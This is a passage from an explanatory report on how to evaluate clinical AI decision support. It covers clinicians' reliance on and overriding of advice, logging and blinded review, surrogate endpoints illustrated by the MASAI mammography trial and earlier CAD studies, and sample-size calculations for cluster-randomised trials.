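Physicians given a single recommendation did better than those told what to avoid (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% CI 1.39 to 3.12). None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, so the trial does not show that any of them helps.

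The single recommendation was optimal in only 31.8% of cases, but physicians decided optimally in 56.3%. Even if every optimal recommendation led to an optimal decision, physicians must have decided optimally in at least 36% of the cases where the recommendation was not optimal ((0.563 − 0.318) / 0.682). They often did this by choosing a treatment one step away from the recommended one, such as the next dose level. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a definite but doubtful recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient. Only seven participants wrote that the advice had this effect on them, though five were in the single-recommendation group.

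Explanations have a mixed record. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which examined explanations or displays of the AI's certainty. These improved understanding or accuracy in 38 studies. In 22, including some of the same studies, the format mattered, and some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance. In an earlier randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell when they were given systematically biased advice, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not restore it.

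Meeting the FDA's condition that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves does not ensure that they catch errors. CORA's physicians could review that basis, and many still accepted wrong answers that looked well supported. A department that adds explanations should therefore measure s with and without them.

### Automatic, interrupting or on request

Advice that clinicians must request cannot help patients if it is never requested. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an emergency department study published in *Nature Medicine*. The study followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, one of which had SHAKED, a tool built on several language models. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the investigators found no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.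 Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.077).

Physicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. With each extra hour on duty, the odds that a physician would open the tool also fell by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% CI 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a physician who opened it for 68% of patients early in a shift would open it for about 36% four hours later.

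Yesil blames fatigue. This is plausible, but later hours may also differ in time of day or bring more patients or different patients. Fatigue within a shift also does not explain a decline over four weeks, because each shift starts afresh. Physicians may have lost interest once the novelty wore off, or learned which cases the tool was good for. They were much more likely to open it for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98), so they were at least choosing when to use it.

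Low use makes an effect on patients hard to detect. If the tool helps only when a physician opens it, and physicians open it for 30% of patients, the average effect across the unit is 30% of the effect per use. A trial then needs about 11 times as many patients (1/0.3²) as one in which physicians always open it. If physicians open it for 68% of patients, the trial needs about twice as many.

At the other extreme, the software acts without being asked. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a hospital alert that called the rapid response team, the staff who come to a ward when a patient deteriorates. Clinicians still chose the treatment, but no one had to notice the alert and decide to make the call. Nahass and colleagues evaluated the alert and found that it was associated with more calls and fewer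 deaths, though other changes in the hospital may have contributed.

Many systems prompt the clinician at a chosen moment. Ceccarelli and colleagues found better results where AI was part of the normal workflow than where it sent passive alerts, but the systems they compared also differed in disease, country and purpose, which may explain some of the difference. In one of their examples, a trial with 20,506 patients, a model identified people who were seriously ill and nudged clinicians to talk with them about their wishes. Such conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.62, while the raw percentages imply an odds ratio of 4.4, so some of the rise probably had other causes. The best evidence on how to deliver advice would come from a trial that gives clinicians identical advice and randomises only whether it interrupts them.

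### Every case or only uncertain ones

Clinicians say they want help most with difficult cases, but the AI may be weakest on those cases. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues compared the sepsis software's recommendations with real treatment decisions in the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, the recommendations were associated with better estimated outcomes. This advantage disappeared when the reasonable treatments varied widely or when several organ systems were abnormal. It did not shrink just because patients were sicker, so a rule that showed the advice only for the sickest patients would not identify the cases where it is unreliable.

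The formula gives a rough test of when to show advice. If u is the clinician's unaided accuracy in a given type of case, advice helps only when a·r + (1 − a)·s is greater than u, which means

a > (u − s) / (r − s)

With r = 0.95, s = 0.30 and u = 0.73, the AI must be right at least 66% of the time. A hospital could hide the advice in any group of cases where the AI's accuracy is below that threshold. But cases that are hard for the AI are usually hard for clinicians too. If their unaided accuracy is 47%, as in the sepsis experiment, the threshold drops to 26%, so even quite poor advice could help. The calculation assumes that r and s are the same for every type of case, which a department would have to check.

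Hiding advice may also lower s as a side effect, because clinicians who know that the software shows only high-confidence advice may place more trust in what it shows.

### Second reader or triage

When the software acts as a second reader, the radiologist judges the scan before seeing the software's advice. The evaluator can count the findings the radiologist then added and the correct findings the radiologist withdrew. This takes longer because the radiologist reads the whole scan and then reviews the software's marks.

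In triage, the software affects care before a clinician has examined the patient. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reports an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with an AI tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. The nurses still assigned the priority. If the software orders the queue itself, a patient it wrongly ranks low waits, and there is no step at which anyone overrides the advice. The measure to track is then the time to treatment for patients who were ranked low and turned out to be seriously ill. Some screening programmes go further and use AI to save reading time, as in the Swedish mammography trial where radiologists' workload fell by 44%.

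### How reliance changes with use

The experiments with written cases took each clinician about an hour or less, but a hospital will use its system for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examined 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They separate the effect of advice into two parts:

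effect after long use = effect at first use + habituation effect

The habituation effect is the difference in accuracy between clinicians who have had the advice all along and clinicians seeing it for the first time. If advice improves accuracy by 8 points at first use but by 3 points after six months, the habituation effect is −5 points. If a trial reported only the 3-point gain, a hospital might replace the model even though the problem is how clinicians have come to use it.

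Wang and Baiocchi consider three patterns, which would change r and s differently. If automation bias grows, clinicians check the advice less, so s falls. If alert fatigue sets in, they stop reading the advice, and both r and s move back towards clinicians' unaided accuracy. If clinicians become better calibrated, they learn where the AI is weak, and both r and s rise.

Average accuracy can hide the first of these patterns almost completely. With the same starting values (a = 0.86, r = 0.95 and s = 0.30), if r rises to 0.97 over a year while s halves to 0.15, final accuracy falls only from 0.859 to 0.855. Clinicians would then be catching half as many of the AI's errors, with almost no change in the monthly accuracy report.

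### What to log

To calculate r and s, a department needs four entries for each decision:

| Entry | When to record it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Before the advice appears | Finding out whether the advice changed anything |
| Advice | When the software produces it, with the version | Calculating the AI's accuracy |
| Final decision | When the clinician signs the order or report | Calculating r and s |
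| Reason | At the moment of an override | Finding causes that the department can fix |

The records that Kirchhoff and colleagues propose include the clinician's response to the advice but not the clinician's first judgement, made before seeing it. This judgement is the hardest entry to collect, and its importance is easy to underrate. In the dermatology experiment, 577 final answers matched correct advice from CORA, but in 467 of these cases the physician had already chosen that answer. Without first judgements in the log, a reader would attribute all 577 answers to CORA, although it had changed only 110.

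Busy clinicians will not write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice for every patient, but a random sample of perhaps one case in ten is enough. Asking for this judgement may change clinicians' behaviour, because a clinician who has committed to an answer may think harder about it or cling to it. The department can check for this by comparing final decisions in the sampled cases with those in the rest.

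The software can also run silently for some patients, as it did for the usual care group in the electrocardiogram trial. Wang and Baiocchi's framework relies on records of this hidden advice. The records show how well clinicians do alone in cases where the AI would have been wrong, and s is hard to interpret without that comparison. An s of 0.34 means that clinicians do worse with the advice if unaided clinicians score 0.52 in the same cases, as they did with CORA, but better with it if unaided clinicians score 0.20.

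Because the AI is wrong in only a minority of cases, the sample has to be fairly large. To estimate an s of about 0.30 to within 10 percentage points, a department needs about 80 cases in which the AI was wrong. If the AI is right 86% of the time, finding that many errors takes roughly 580 cases in which someone has established the right answer.

A short menu with room for a comment is enough to record why a clinician dismissed the advice: it was wrong, the clinician had already acted on it, the patient declined, it did not apply to this patient, or there was no time. Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these records. Strong and colleagues found that 41 of the 57 studies that measured trust relied on clinicians' self-reports. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of physicians in each group said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident, including in the group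 whose scores on diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases.

### Why the override rate says little

Vendors and hospitals often report how many alerts clinicians override, because the software can count overrides automatically. Suppose three clinics each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 140 are wrong, and each clinic overrides exactly 140.

| Clinic | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Correct final decisions |
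|---|---|---|---|
| A overrides only wrong advice | 0 | 140 | 1,000 |
| B overrides at random | 120 | 20 | 760 |
| C overrides only right advice | 140 | 0 | 720 |

All three report an override rate of 14%. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped checking its advice.

In the sepsis experiment, physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, so a strict count would record nearly three-quarters of the advice as overridden. Physicians who saw several options picked one of them 38.5% of the time. The physicians with a single recommendation made more optimal decisions, even though a dashboard of agreement rates would rank their format lower. Many of their "overrides" were adjustments to the recommended plan, which a log should record as a separate category.

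### Reviewing overrides with a blinded panel

Someone has to decide which overrides were right. A workable procedure is as follows:

1. The department draws a random sample of overrides and another of advice that clinicians followed.
2. A staff member removes the AI's advice, the clinician's name and decision, and everything that happened afterwards.
3. Two specialists independently write down what they would have done with the information available at the time. A third settles disagreements.
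4. The department then restores the hidden entries and places each case in one of the four cells of the first table.
5. Where a later test has confirmed the diagnosis, the department compares it with both the advice and the panel's answer.

Reviewers who see the AI's answer may anchor on it, as clinicians do, and reviewers who know that the patient died tend to judge the decision more harshly. Both experiments described above took precautions against such bias. The graders in the trial by Everett and colleagues did not know whether an answer came from a physician or the AI, and the sepsis panel rated the treatments before any physician took part in the experiment.

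The sample has to include advice that clinicians followed, because over-reliance means following wrong advice, and a panel that reviewed only overrides would find no cases of it. Suppose that clinicians overrode 140 of 1,000 pieces of advice and followed 860, and that the panel reviews all the overrides and 86 (one in ten) of the pieces that were followed. If it finds that 5 of those 86 were wrong, the department can estimate about 50 cases of over-reliance among the 860. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 112, so a larger sample would be worth the effort.

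Panels can miss errors when nobody ordered a test. If the software finds no sign of disease and the clinician agrees, the record may contain nothing that would reveal a missed disease, and even a careful panel will approve the decision. The department can offer the test to a random sample of these patients, or follow them up and count late diagnoses.

### Review that loosens in stages

Reviewing every decision is expensive, so a programme may start with strict review and loosen it as cases accumulate. Suppose an AI issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of creams, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after the prescriptions are issued, and then checks a random sample of 20 a week. Only the first 100 patients therefore have a clinician in the loop. After that, the physician audits the AI's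 decisions and may find an error only after the patient has started the cream.

How much such a review can find depends mostly on how rare the errors are. The table gives the chance that reviewers find at least one serious error, assuming they recognise any they see.

| True rate of serious errors | In 100 patients | In 500 patients | In one weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Over 99% | 64% |
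| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.2% |

Reviewing the first 100 patients is enough to expose a system that often goes wrong. If reviewers find no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 cases without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6% (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). Such rates may be acceptable for a mild skin cream but would not be for a drug that can kill. The weekly samples would detect a sudden, large deterioration, for instance after a software update, within a few weeks, but would probably miss a small one for a year or more.

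The table's figures also overstate how many errors reviewers will catch. A physician who approves an AI's prescription has already seen the advice, and anchoring is most likely in this arrangement. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, the chance of finding a problem that affects 1 in 100 patients among the first 100 drops from 63% to 26%. The programme could measure the catch rate by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue and intercepting any approved ones before they reach a patient.

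The programme should move from one stage to the next based on results as well as the number of patients. It should set a limit on errors in advance and return to full review after a major update. A physician who checks a prescription the same week still cannot know whether the patient's skin cleared or scarred, or whether the rash was acne. To find out, the programme would have to contact patients months later and compare them with similar patients who saw a doctor.

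## Choosing early measures that can stand in for late outcomes

Evaluators can tell within months whether a rash has cleared, but they need far longer to judge breast cancer screening. *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40* (Moss, Waller and colleagues, 2005) describes a British trial that randomised 160,921 women, with the first count of deaths planned after an average of ten years. Evaluators who cannot wait that long look for a surrogate outcome, an earlier measure that can stand in for the late one.

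### Prentice's conditions

A measure that merely goes along with the late outcome is not good enough. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter definition: a measure is a surrogate only if testing whether treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether treatment affects the true outcome. Write W for the trial arm (AI or usual care), S for the early measure and Y for the late outcome. Two conditions are then needed:

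- P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S). Once S is known, the arm gives no further information about Y.
- P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). S does give information about Y.

Prentice stated both conditions in terms of hazard rates, so that S and the risk can change during follow-up. He also excluded treatments that change S in ways whose effects on Y exactly cancel out.

The first condition is the hardest to meet because the whole effect of treatment must pass through S. A surrogate is therefore specific to a kind of treatment. Blood pressure may stand in for heart disease in comparisons of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in comparisons of cholesterol drugs, which act by another route.

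Prentice applied the conditions to breast screening, with "advanced cancer" standing in for death. The category has to be broad enough that cancers outside it almost never kill, but narrow enough that women in it face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened. These requirements conflict because a broad category includes both tumours that barely qualify as advanced and tumours that have spread widely, and screening can change the proportion of each.

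Interval cancers fail the first condition when used alone. Suppose software finds a tumour that radiologists would otherwise have found at the woman's next screening, two years later. Earlier treatment may save her life, but she has no interval cancer in either case.

### Predicting for patients and predicting for trials

A measure can predict very well which patients will do badly and still be useless for judging a treatment. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from 12 trials of drug treatment before breast cancer surgery, with 11,955 patients. Patients whose surgical specimen contained no remaining tumour, a "complete response", later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the other patients (hazard ratio 0.44, 95% CI 0.39 to 0.51).

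Across the trials, however, drugs that produced more complete responses did not reliably prevent more relapses. Treatment effects on complete response explained 3% of the variation in treatment effects on relapse (a trial-level R² of 0.03). In another group of breast cancer trials, effects on survival without recurrence predicted effects on overall survival well, with an R² of 0.85.

Buyse and colleagues give three explanations for such a gap. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever drug they get. A drug may affect survival directly, for instance through a lethal side effect. Doctors also react to the early result, and if they treat patients without a complete response more aggressively, they may erase the difference in survival between the original treatments.

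Trial-level evidence can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the tumour grew predicted survival almost perfectly in 10 early trials (R² 0.98). In a later analysis of 22 trials, when doctors had more drugs to offer after the tumour grew, R² was 0.46.

Cancer screening trials show that how well an early measure stands in for a late outcome depends heavily on the disease. In *Cancer Screening metrics* (2024), the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, summarises its comparison of late-stage cancer with cancer deaths. In lung and ovarian screening, the two fell by similar amounts. In breast screening they were closely related, but deaths fell much less than late-stage cancers. The fitted slope was 0.28, so an extra 10-point reduction in late-stage breast cancer went with an extra reduction of about 3 points in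 deaths. The breast cancer relationship is uncertain, because there were only six trials and the interval for the correlation ran from −0.26 to 0.96. For colorectal and prostate cancer, the relationship was weak.

Finding a cancer earlier doesn't help if it is fatal whenever doctors find it. If the cancer would still be curable later, finding it earlier doesn't save a life, although it may make treatment easier.

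### The surrogate index, step by step

One early measure rarely captures the whole effect of a treatment, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several. The method requires a trial with early measures and an older data set that includes the late outcome. The older data need not record who received the treatment.

1. In the older data, estimate E[Y | S, X], the average late outcome for people with early measures S and baseline characteristics X, such as age.
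2. Apply that formula to every patient in both arms of the trial. This gives each patient a predicted late outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the usual care arm from the average in the AI arm.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment. They set aside the long-term results from one county, Riverside, and built the index using data from three other places. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on the first 18 months gave an estimate of 6.1 points, while assuming that the early effect would last gave 11.7. This was a fairly easy test because the nine-year average included the 18 months used to predict it, an overlap that does not exist between tumour size at diagnosis and death ten years later.

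The method rests on three assumptions:

| Assumption | In symbols | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W independent of potential Y and S, given X | The arms were alike at the start, as randomisation ensures |
| Surrogacy | Y independent of W, given S and X | All of the AI's effect passes through the early measures |
| Comparability | Y independent of the data set, given S and X | The same early result means the same prognosis in the trial as in the older data |

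An evaluator with only these two data sets cannot test surrogacy or comparability, because no patient has both a known trial arm and a known late outcome. One threat to these assumptions is a hidden cause, such as frailty, that may lead to both a late diagnosis and an early death. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant for such cases. Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of indices that have matched known long-term results, which would be more reassuring than arguing for surrogacy again each time.

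### When the AI finds milder disease

AI that finds more disease can violate both assumptions at once. In an invented example of this, women with an early cancer in the older data have a 5% risk of dying from it within ten years, and those with an advanced cancer have a 30% risk. For simplicity, the example leaves out deaths among women with no diagnosis.

| Per 100,000 women | Standard reading | AI-supported reading |
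|---|---|---|
| Early cancers | 500 | 650 |
| Advanced cancers | 200 | 170 |
| Predicted deaths | 500 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.30 = 85 | 650 × 0.05 + 170 × 0.30 = 83.5 |

The index predicts 1.5 deaths avoided. Suppose the software caught 30 cancers early that would otherwise have become advanced, and the other 120 additional cancers would never have harmed anyone. The index wrongly includes 120 × 0.05 = 6 deaths from these harmless cancers, so it understates the benefit, which is actually 1.5 + 6 = 7.5 deaths avoided.

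The error can also go the other way. Slow-growing tumours stay visible on mammograms for longer, so software is likely to catch many of them. If the 30 cancers it caught early were so mild that doctors could have treated them just as well at the advanced stage, finding them early avoided no deaths.

| What is true of the additional cancers | Deaths avoided per 100,000 | Women overdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
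| The 120 are harmless and the 30 benefit fully | 7.5 | 120 |
| The 120 are harmless and the 30 were curable at either stage | 0 | 120 |

The early measures are the same in both rows. Under Athey and colleagues' bias formulas, about 5.2 of the 6 wrongly predicted deaths come from the failure of surrogacy, because early cancers in the AI arm are milder than those in the other arm. The remaining 0.8 comes from the failure of comparability, because early cancers in the trial as a whole are milder than those in the older data.

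Survival among diagnosed patients is even more misleading. In the last row, 85 women die in each arm, but deaths per diagnosed cancer fall from 12.1% (85/700) to 10.4% (85/820). The evaluator should divide by the number of women randomised, not the number diagnosed. The same applies to the small growths that AI helps doctors find at colonoscopy.

### A prediction that investigators could check

The British trial offers a rare chance to compare such a prediction with what happened. Moss and colleagues used the size, grade and spread of 1,287 cancers to predict deaths within ten years. The women invited for screening had 8% more invasive cancers than the control group, so the investigators had to remove cancers that screening had merely brought forward. They estimated the chance that a cancer found by screening would still have caused no symptoms n years later as

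p = e^(−n/m)

where m is the average time for which a tumour is detectable but silent. They took m to be about one year for invasive cancers. Without this adjustment the predicted reduction in deaths was 4 to 6%. With it, the reduction was 10 to 11%.

The actual reduction was more than twice as large as the early measures had predicted. HealthDay's *Breast cancer mortality decreased with mammography from age 40* reports 83 deaths among 53,883 invited women at ten years and 219 among 106,953 others, a 25% lower death rate. *Effect of mammographic screening from age 40 years on breast cancer mortality* (2020) reports that after ten years the relative reduction faded while the absolute reduction stayed constant. A prediction therefore has to specify the year it applies to.

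### The Swedish MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on AI in cancer screening comes from the MASAI trial, which used interval cancers as its early measure. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The investigators randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and later excluded 19.

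In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each one from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, with suspicious areas highlighted. The AI group required 61,248 readings, compared with 109,692 in the control group, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half*.

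| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (95% CI 0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | P = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | P = 0.88 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 | Descriptive only |
| Interval cancers larger than 20 mm | 38 | 48 | Descriptive only |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types (not luminal A) | 43 | 59 | Descriptive only |

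The main question was whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, with a margin of 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so AI-supported reading met this criterion, but narrowly. By a standard approximation, two or three more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past the margin. The result is still useful for a screening programme short of radiologists, because AI-supported reading achieved a similar interval cancer rate with far fewer readings.

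### Why the "12% reduction" is not established

Many reports presented the ratio of 0.88 as a proven fall in interval cancers. *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) said that AI "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%", and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) described "significant decreases". ScienceBlog opened with 12% fewer "aggressive" cancers, although the figure covers all interval cancers.

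The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a gap of 11. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 (√(82 + 93)). If the two ways of reading were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur 41% of the time (P = 0.41). The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

A trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of confirming a true fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000. ScienceBlog reports that about 20 to 30% of interval cancers could have been visible on the previous mammogram, so even perfect reading would not prevent most of them.

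The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, gives the detection rates as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. If detection had risen to 6.4 while interval cancers stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have reached 78.4% (6.4/8.16). About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening.

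### Deaths and overdiagnosis after MASAI

MASAI's results so far do not include deaths from breast cancer. *Outcome of breast cancer screening in Denmark* notes that in earlier randomised trials, a low interval cancer rate, a high detection rate and a high share of small tumours predicted a later fall in deaths, which gives some reason for optimism. But those trials tested screening itself, whereas MASAI compared two ways of reading the same kind of mammogram. Nobody can calculate a trial-level R² for AI reading until several trials have counted both interval cancers and deaths.

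It is equally unclear how much of the extra detection is overdiagnosis. The detection rates imply that screening found about 74 more cancers in the AI group, which later had 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 63 or so may be tumours that the next screening would have found or that would never have caused harm. The AI group had more in-situ cancers, in which the abnormal cells have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, without a matching fall in in-situ interval cancers. ScienceBlog describes a similar pattern for luminal A cancers, a slower-growing invasive type, whose detection rose by 21%.

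The European position paper interprets the additional cancers more favourably, as a sign of real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence against overdiagnosis, since a tumour that would never have harmed the patient is also likely to be small and confined to the breast.

The lack of a fall in interval cancers does not prove overdiagnosis either. If slow-growing tumours cause no symptoms for an average of four years, the formula from the British trial implies that 61% of them would still cause none after two years (e^(−2/4)), so they could not yet have appeared as interval cancers. The next screening rounds will help if investigators compare the total number of cancers found in each group since the trial began. This comparison becomes much less informative once the control group's mammograms are also read with AI, because the software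 may then find the same kind of harmless tumours in that group.

### The earlier generation of computer-aided detection

American clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms based on early measures. The software marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. In early studies, CAD marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked on old films, and some clinics found more cancers after they began using it.

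A 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD. After those seven introduced it, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20.

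A larger study found that CAD had not improved with digital images and experience. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 323,973 women who had digital mammograms between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. Radiologists using CAD found more in-situ cancers (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000) but no more invasive ones.

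Among the 107 radiologists who read images both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. They may have relied too much on the absence of a CAD mark. Neither study was randomised, so differences between patients or clinics could explain part of the results, but both studies' findings are hard to reconcile with the benefit expected from the early measures.

Older programs mostly looked for features specified by engineers, such as clusters of calcium specks, while current systems learn from large collections of images. Transpara's developers trained it on more than 200,000 mammograms. It also scores the examination as a whole, so a programme can use the score to decide how many radiologists should read each examination. MASAI was a randomised trial that compared Transpara with reading by two radiologists, whereas the American studies compared CAD with ordinary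 American practice, usually a single reader.

These are good reasons to expect better results, but some of the old uncertainty remains. MASAI covered one screening round at one reading centre with experienced radiologists, and Transpara still highlights suspicious areas, as CAD did. According to ScienceBlog, several Swedish and Danish programmes have already introduced AI, largely because they lack staff.

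### Choosing a set of measures

An evaluator can choose early measures before a trial or rollout as follows:

1. Name the patient-important outcome and the year by which it should change. For breast screening this might be deaths from breast cancer within ten years of the first AI-supported mammogram.
2. List the routes by which the advice could affect that outcome, including harmful ones, and mark those that each candidate measure would miss.
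3. Look for trial-level evidence on each candidate, and check whether it comes from similar patients, similar treatment and a similar use of software. If the only evidence is that the measure predicts which patients do badly, treat it as a description of care and make no claim about late outcomes.
4. Pair any measure that improves when the software finds more disease with one that improves only when the software finds it in time. Divide both by the number of people randomised or invited.
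5. Add the harms, and set a limit for each before seeing any results.
6. Calculate the expected late effect under at least two assumptions about how dangerous the additional cases are.
7. Fix a date for comparing the prediction with the late outcome itself.

For AI-supported mammography, steps 2 to 5 might lead to this set:

| Measure per 1,000 women | What it helps to detect | How it can mislead |
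|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | Tumours that readers missed | Events are rare, so chance differences are large |
| Cancers found at screening, by size, grade and spread | Which kinds of cancer the AI adds | Harmless tumours look like early diagnoses |
| Advanced cancers over at least two rounds | Whether cancers were found before they spread | Some were curable, or incurable, at either stage |
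| All cancers over several rounds | Overdiagnosis | The control group may start to use AI |
| Recalls and biopsies that find no cancer | False alarms | A low number may mean that readers miss more |
| Interval cancers after a low AI score | Harm from having only one reader | Results depend on the software version |

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before. An evaluator who looked only at cancers that radiologists had already found would see a clear improvement and miss the lack of progress on interval cancers. More than half of the interval cancers still scored below 10, and under MASAI's rules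 only one radiologist would read those mammograms.

*Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology* reviews earlier studies that looked at interval and screen-detected cancers together. If detection rises and interval cancers fall by a similar number, the software is probably finding tumours that would soon have caused symptoms. If detection rises without any fall in interval cancers, overdiagnosis becomes more likely, though very slow-growing tumours can produce the same pattern for years.

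For step 6, the reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* recommends that investigators with a well-validated surrogate publish the predicted effect on the late outcome, its uncertainty and the equation they used, and discuss the balance of benefit and harm. In the invented example, the most favourable assumption gives 16 women overdiagnosed for each death avoided (120/7.5), and the least favourable gives 120 women overdiagnosed and no deaths avoided. A screening programme should decide before the trial whether it would accept 16 women overdiagnosed for each death avoided, because early measures alone will not show which assumption is correct.

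## Running a randomised trial with patient outcomes

Some outcomes that matter to patients occur soon enough for a trial to measure them directly, unlike deaths from breast cancer, which take a decade to count. Large trials in Kenya, China and Taiwan have followed patients for two weeks to a year to test whether decision support reduced treatment failures, strokes or deaths. The investigators randomised clinicians in Kenya, hospitals in China and patients in Taiwan. The unit of randomisation affects how many patients a trial needs and how far its result can be trusted.

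### Choosing what to randomise

| Unit | How the trial works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The software shows its advice for some of a clinician's patients and hides it for others | Clinicians may apply what they learn from the advice to all their patients |
| Clinician | Some clinicians always have the advice and others never do | Colleagues share patients and ideas |
| Clinic or hospital | Everyone at a site works in the same way | There are few sites, and they may differ from the start |
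| Start date (a "stepped-wedge" trial) | Every site begins without the software and switches it on at a date set by chance | Other changes over time can look like an effect |

The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* describes a stepped-wedge trial at four comprehensive stroke centres. Clot removal started 11 minutes sooner after the centres introduced software that detected blocked brain arteries and messaged the team. With only four centres, an unrelated change at one hospital could account for much of that difference.

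Contamination occurs when the AI's advice also affects patients in the control group. A clinician who has read hundreds of AI comments on diagnosis may treat the next patient differently even with the software switched off. Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomised clinicians rather than patients in their trial in Kenya. Randomising patients is more reasonable when the AI gives alerts that a particular patient is in danger, because a clinician learns much less from such an alert that applies to the next patient.

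If a share c of control patients get the full effect of the decision support (contamination), the trial measures only (1 − c) of the true difference and needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many patients. With 20% contamination, that is 56% more. The extra patients restore the chance of a significant result, but the estimated benefit is still 20% too small.

### The design effect and the sample size

Randomising clinicians or hospitals reduces contamination but makes each patient less informative. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, because they share that clinician's habits and often a neighbourhood. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between clusters (here, clinicians). If each cluster has m patients, the required sample grows by the design effect:

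design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula follows from the variance of a cluster's average. Each patient's result is correlated with those of the m − 1 others in the cluster, and each of these correlations adds ρ times the variance that independent patients would give.

Suppose that 2.0% of patients have a treatment failure and the investigators want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. With independent patients, each arm needs

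n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.020 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If each clinician sees 90 patients and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89, and each arm needs about 20,400 patients.

| Patients per clinician | Design effect (ρ = 0.01) | Patients per arm | Clinicians per arm |
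|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.29 | 13,900 | 464 |
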